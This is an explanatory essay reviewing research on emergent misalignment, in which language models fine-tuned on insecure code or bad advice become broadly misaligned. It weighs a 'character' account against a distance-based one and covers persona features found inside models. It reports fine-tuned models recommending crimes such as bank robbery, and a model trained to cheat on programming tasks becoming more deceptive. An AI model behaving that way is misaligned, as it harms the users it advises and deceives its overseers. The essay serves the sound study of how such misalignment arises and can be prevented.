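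Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, but training on correct answers in the same fields did not, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

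Emergent misalignment is far from certain, however. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, but half of their training examples were ordinary conversations. Only one of the six showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test for misalignment, although it became more deceptive in other ways.

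The size of the effect also depends on how people measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. They warn that published rates of misbehavior depend on the choice of questions, judge and cutoff. Models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

### A narrow rule and a broad character

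Marks and colleagues explain these results by treating each training example as evidence about a character. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, real and fictional. Fine-tuning then makes the chatbot more like whoever would plausibly have written the example answers. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without saying so is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

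In terms of probabilities, the support for each description of the chatbot is proportional to

P(description) × P(examples | description)

where the first factor is the prior. Suppose there are three descriptions. The ordinary assistant has a prior of 98.9% and gives insecure code 5% of the time. The broad character is malicious in everything, with a prior of 1%. The narrow one writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful, with a prior of 0.1%, because few texts come from such a person. The last two give insecure code 90% of the time.

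| Insecure answers in training | Ordinary assistant | Broad character | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 71.2% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The examples quickly rule out the ordinary assistant. But the ratio between the other two stays at the prior's 10 to 1, however many insecure answers there are.

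The same arithmetic may explain why ordinary conversations in the training data suppress the effect. If the narrow rule always produces a helpful reply to an everyday question and the broad character does so half the time, four such replies reduce the odds in favor of the broad character from 10 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1. The arithmetic is also consistent with a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers rewrite the training requests so that the user openly asks for insecure code. An ordinary assistant would then comply as often as a malicious one, so the probabilities would stay at their starting values. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on the same code no longer become broadly misaligned.

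But the result is sensitive to how often the broad character gives insecure code. If the rate were 85% instead of 90%, the narrow rule would overtake the broad character after 41 examples, and Betley and colleagues used thousands. An exact calculation would therefore favour the broad character only if it fitted the examples almost perfectly. Real training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps rather than calculating these probabilities, so a change that quickly reduces the penalty may win because little penalty then remains to push the model towards a better-fitting alternative. In that case, "prior" partly means how easily training can make a given change to the existing network.

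Some results suggest that models learn a broad change in behaviour more easily than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule in search of a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. But a narrower solution can exist. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning spread behaviour from one subject to another at a similar rate across model families and sizes. When the researchers updated only the last three layers, models could learn the training behaviour without unsafe transfer to other subjects. The examples were therefore compatible with both outcomes, and which one occurred depended partly on which parameters were updated.

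### Evidence for characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the broad character in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal numbers into features. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

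Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, for wrong answers in four fields, and misalignment spread beyond those fields. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, they infer that training probably drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

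In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four openly available models. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is consistent with the features originating in pretraining, but it doesn't prove that those texts created them.

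The fine-tuned model's insecure code is data bias by the first section's test, since a model that faithfully copied the examples would write it too. Its answer about bank robbery fills a gap, because the examples contain nothing on that subject. If the character account is right, the material for that answer came from pretraining, as GPT-4o's preference for orderly curves plausibly did.

### Distance as a rival explanation

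Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to similar questions and fades as the questions become less similar. They reject the idea of a general evil persona. To test their proposal, they chose 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far its internal numbers for each question were from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100.

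Questions closer to the training examples got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. Three of the four datasets, all except the insecure code, also have a confounding factor, because open-ended questions tend to lie closer to examples of advice.

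Misalignment depended on the form of the examples as well as their content. Presenting the same material as programming tasks instead of advice or conversation lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. An internal direction for misalignment found in one model also did not carry over to another. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

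Their most direct test against the persona account compares fine-tuned models with the original models playing an evil character, either on instruction or after eight examples. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness for four models:

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
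| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Fine-tuning does produce the only consistent pattern, but the near-zero average for the evil instruction includes a strong negative correlation in Olmo and a strong positive one in Gemma, so "no trend" describes neither model well. The result is evidence against a uniformly evil character, but less clear evidence against one that appears mainly in situations like those in training.

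Distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear better than it explains what form it takes. A question about money may lie close to the car advice, but that doesn't explain why the model suggests robbing a bank instead of giving a bad financial tip. When Li and colleagues made a small change to a question by adding random tokens to the end, the harmfulness of the answers changed a lot, and distance did not reliably predict how. A direction they fitted to the model's internal numbers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

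*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same bad financial advice in a model's prompt in two different roles, without any fine-tuning. When the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, 32.4% of the scored replies to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it appeared as documents. The character account predicts this difference, because a document by somebody else is little evidence about the assistant. However, Li and colleagues' table shows that examples in a prompt can have different effects from fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning.

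Some of the evidence about mechanisms may also reflect superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in their insecure-code model with 35 short training steps on correct code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This fits the idea that the model has adopted a broad character that training can switch off as easily as on. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly fast recovery and traced much of it to differences in the length of the example answers. When the lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

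The two accounts can be combined if characters can be near or far from each other inside a model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested how far training under one set of opening instructions affects a chatbot's behaviour without them. Fine-tuning the model on a different task beforehand increased this effect. It also brought the internal pattern for the character under those instructions closer to the pattern for the default assistant. The researchers then deliberately reduced the distance by training the model to respond similarly to unrelated web text with and without the instructions. Later fine-tuning again had a greater effect on behaviour without the instructions.
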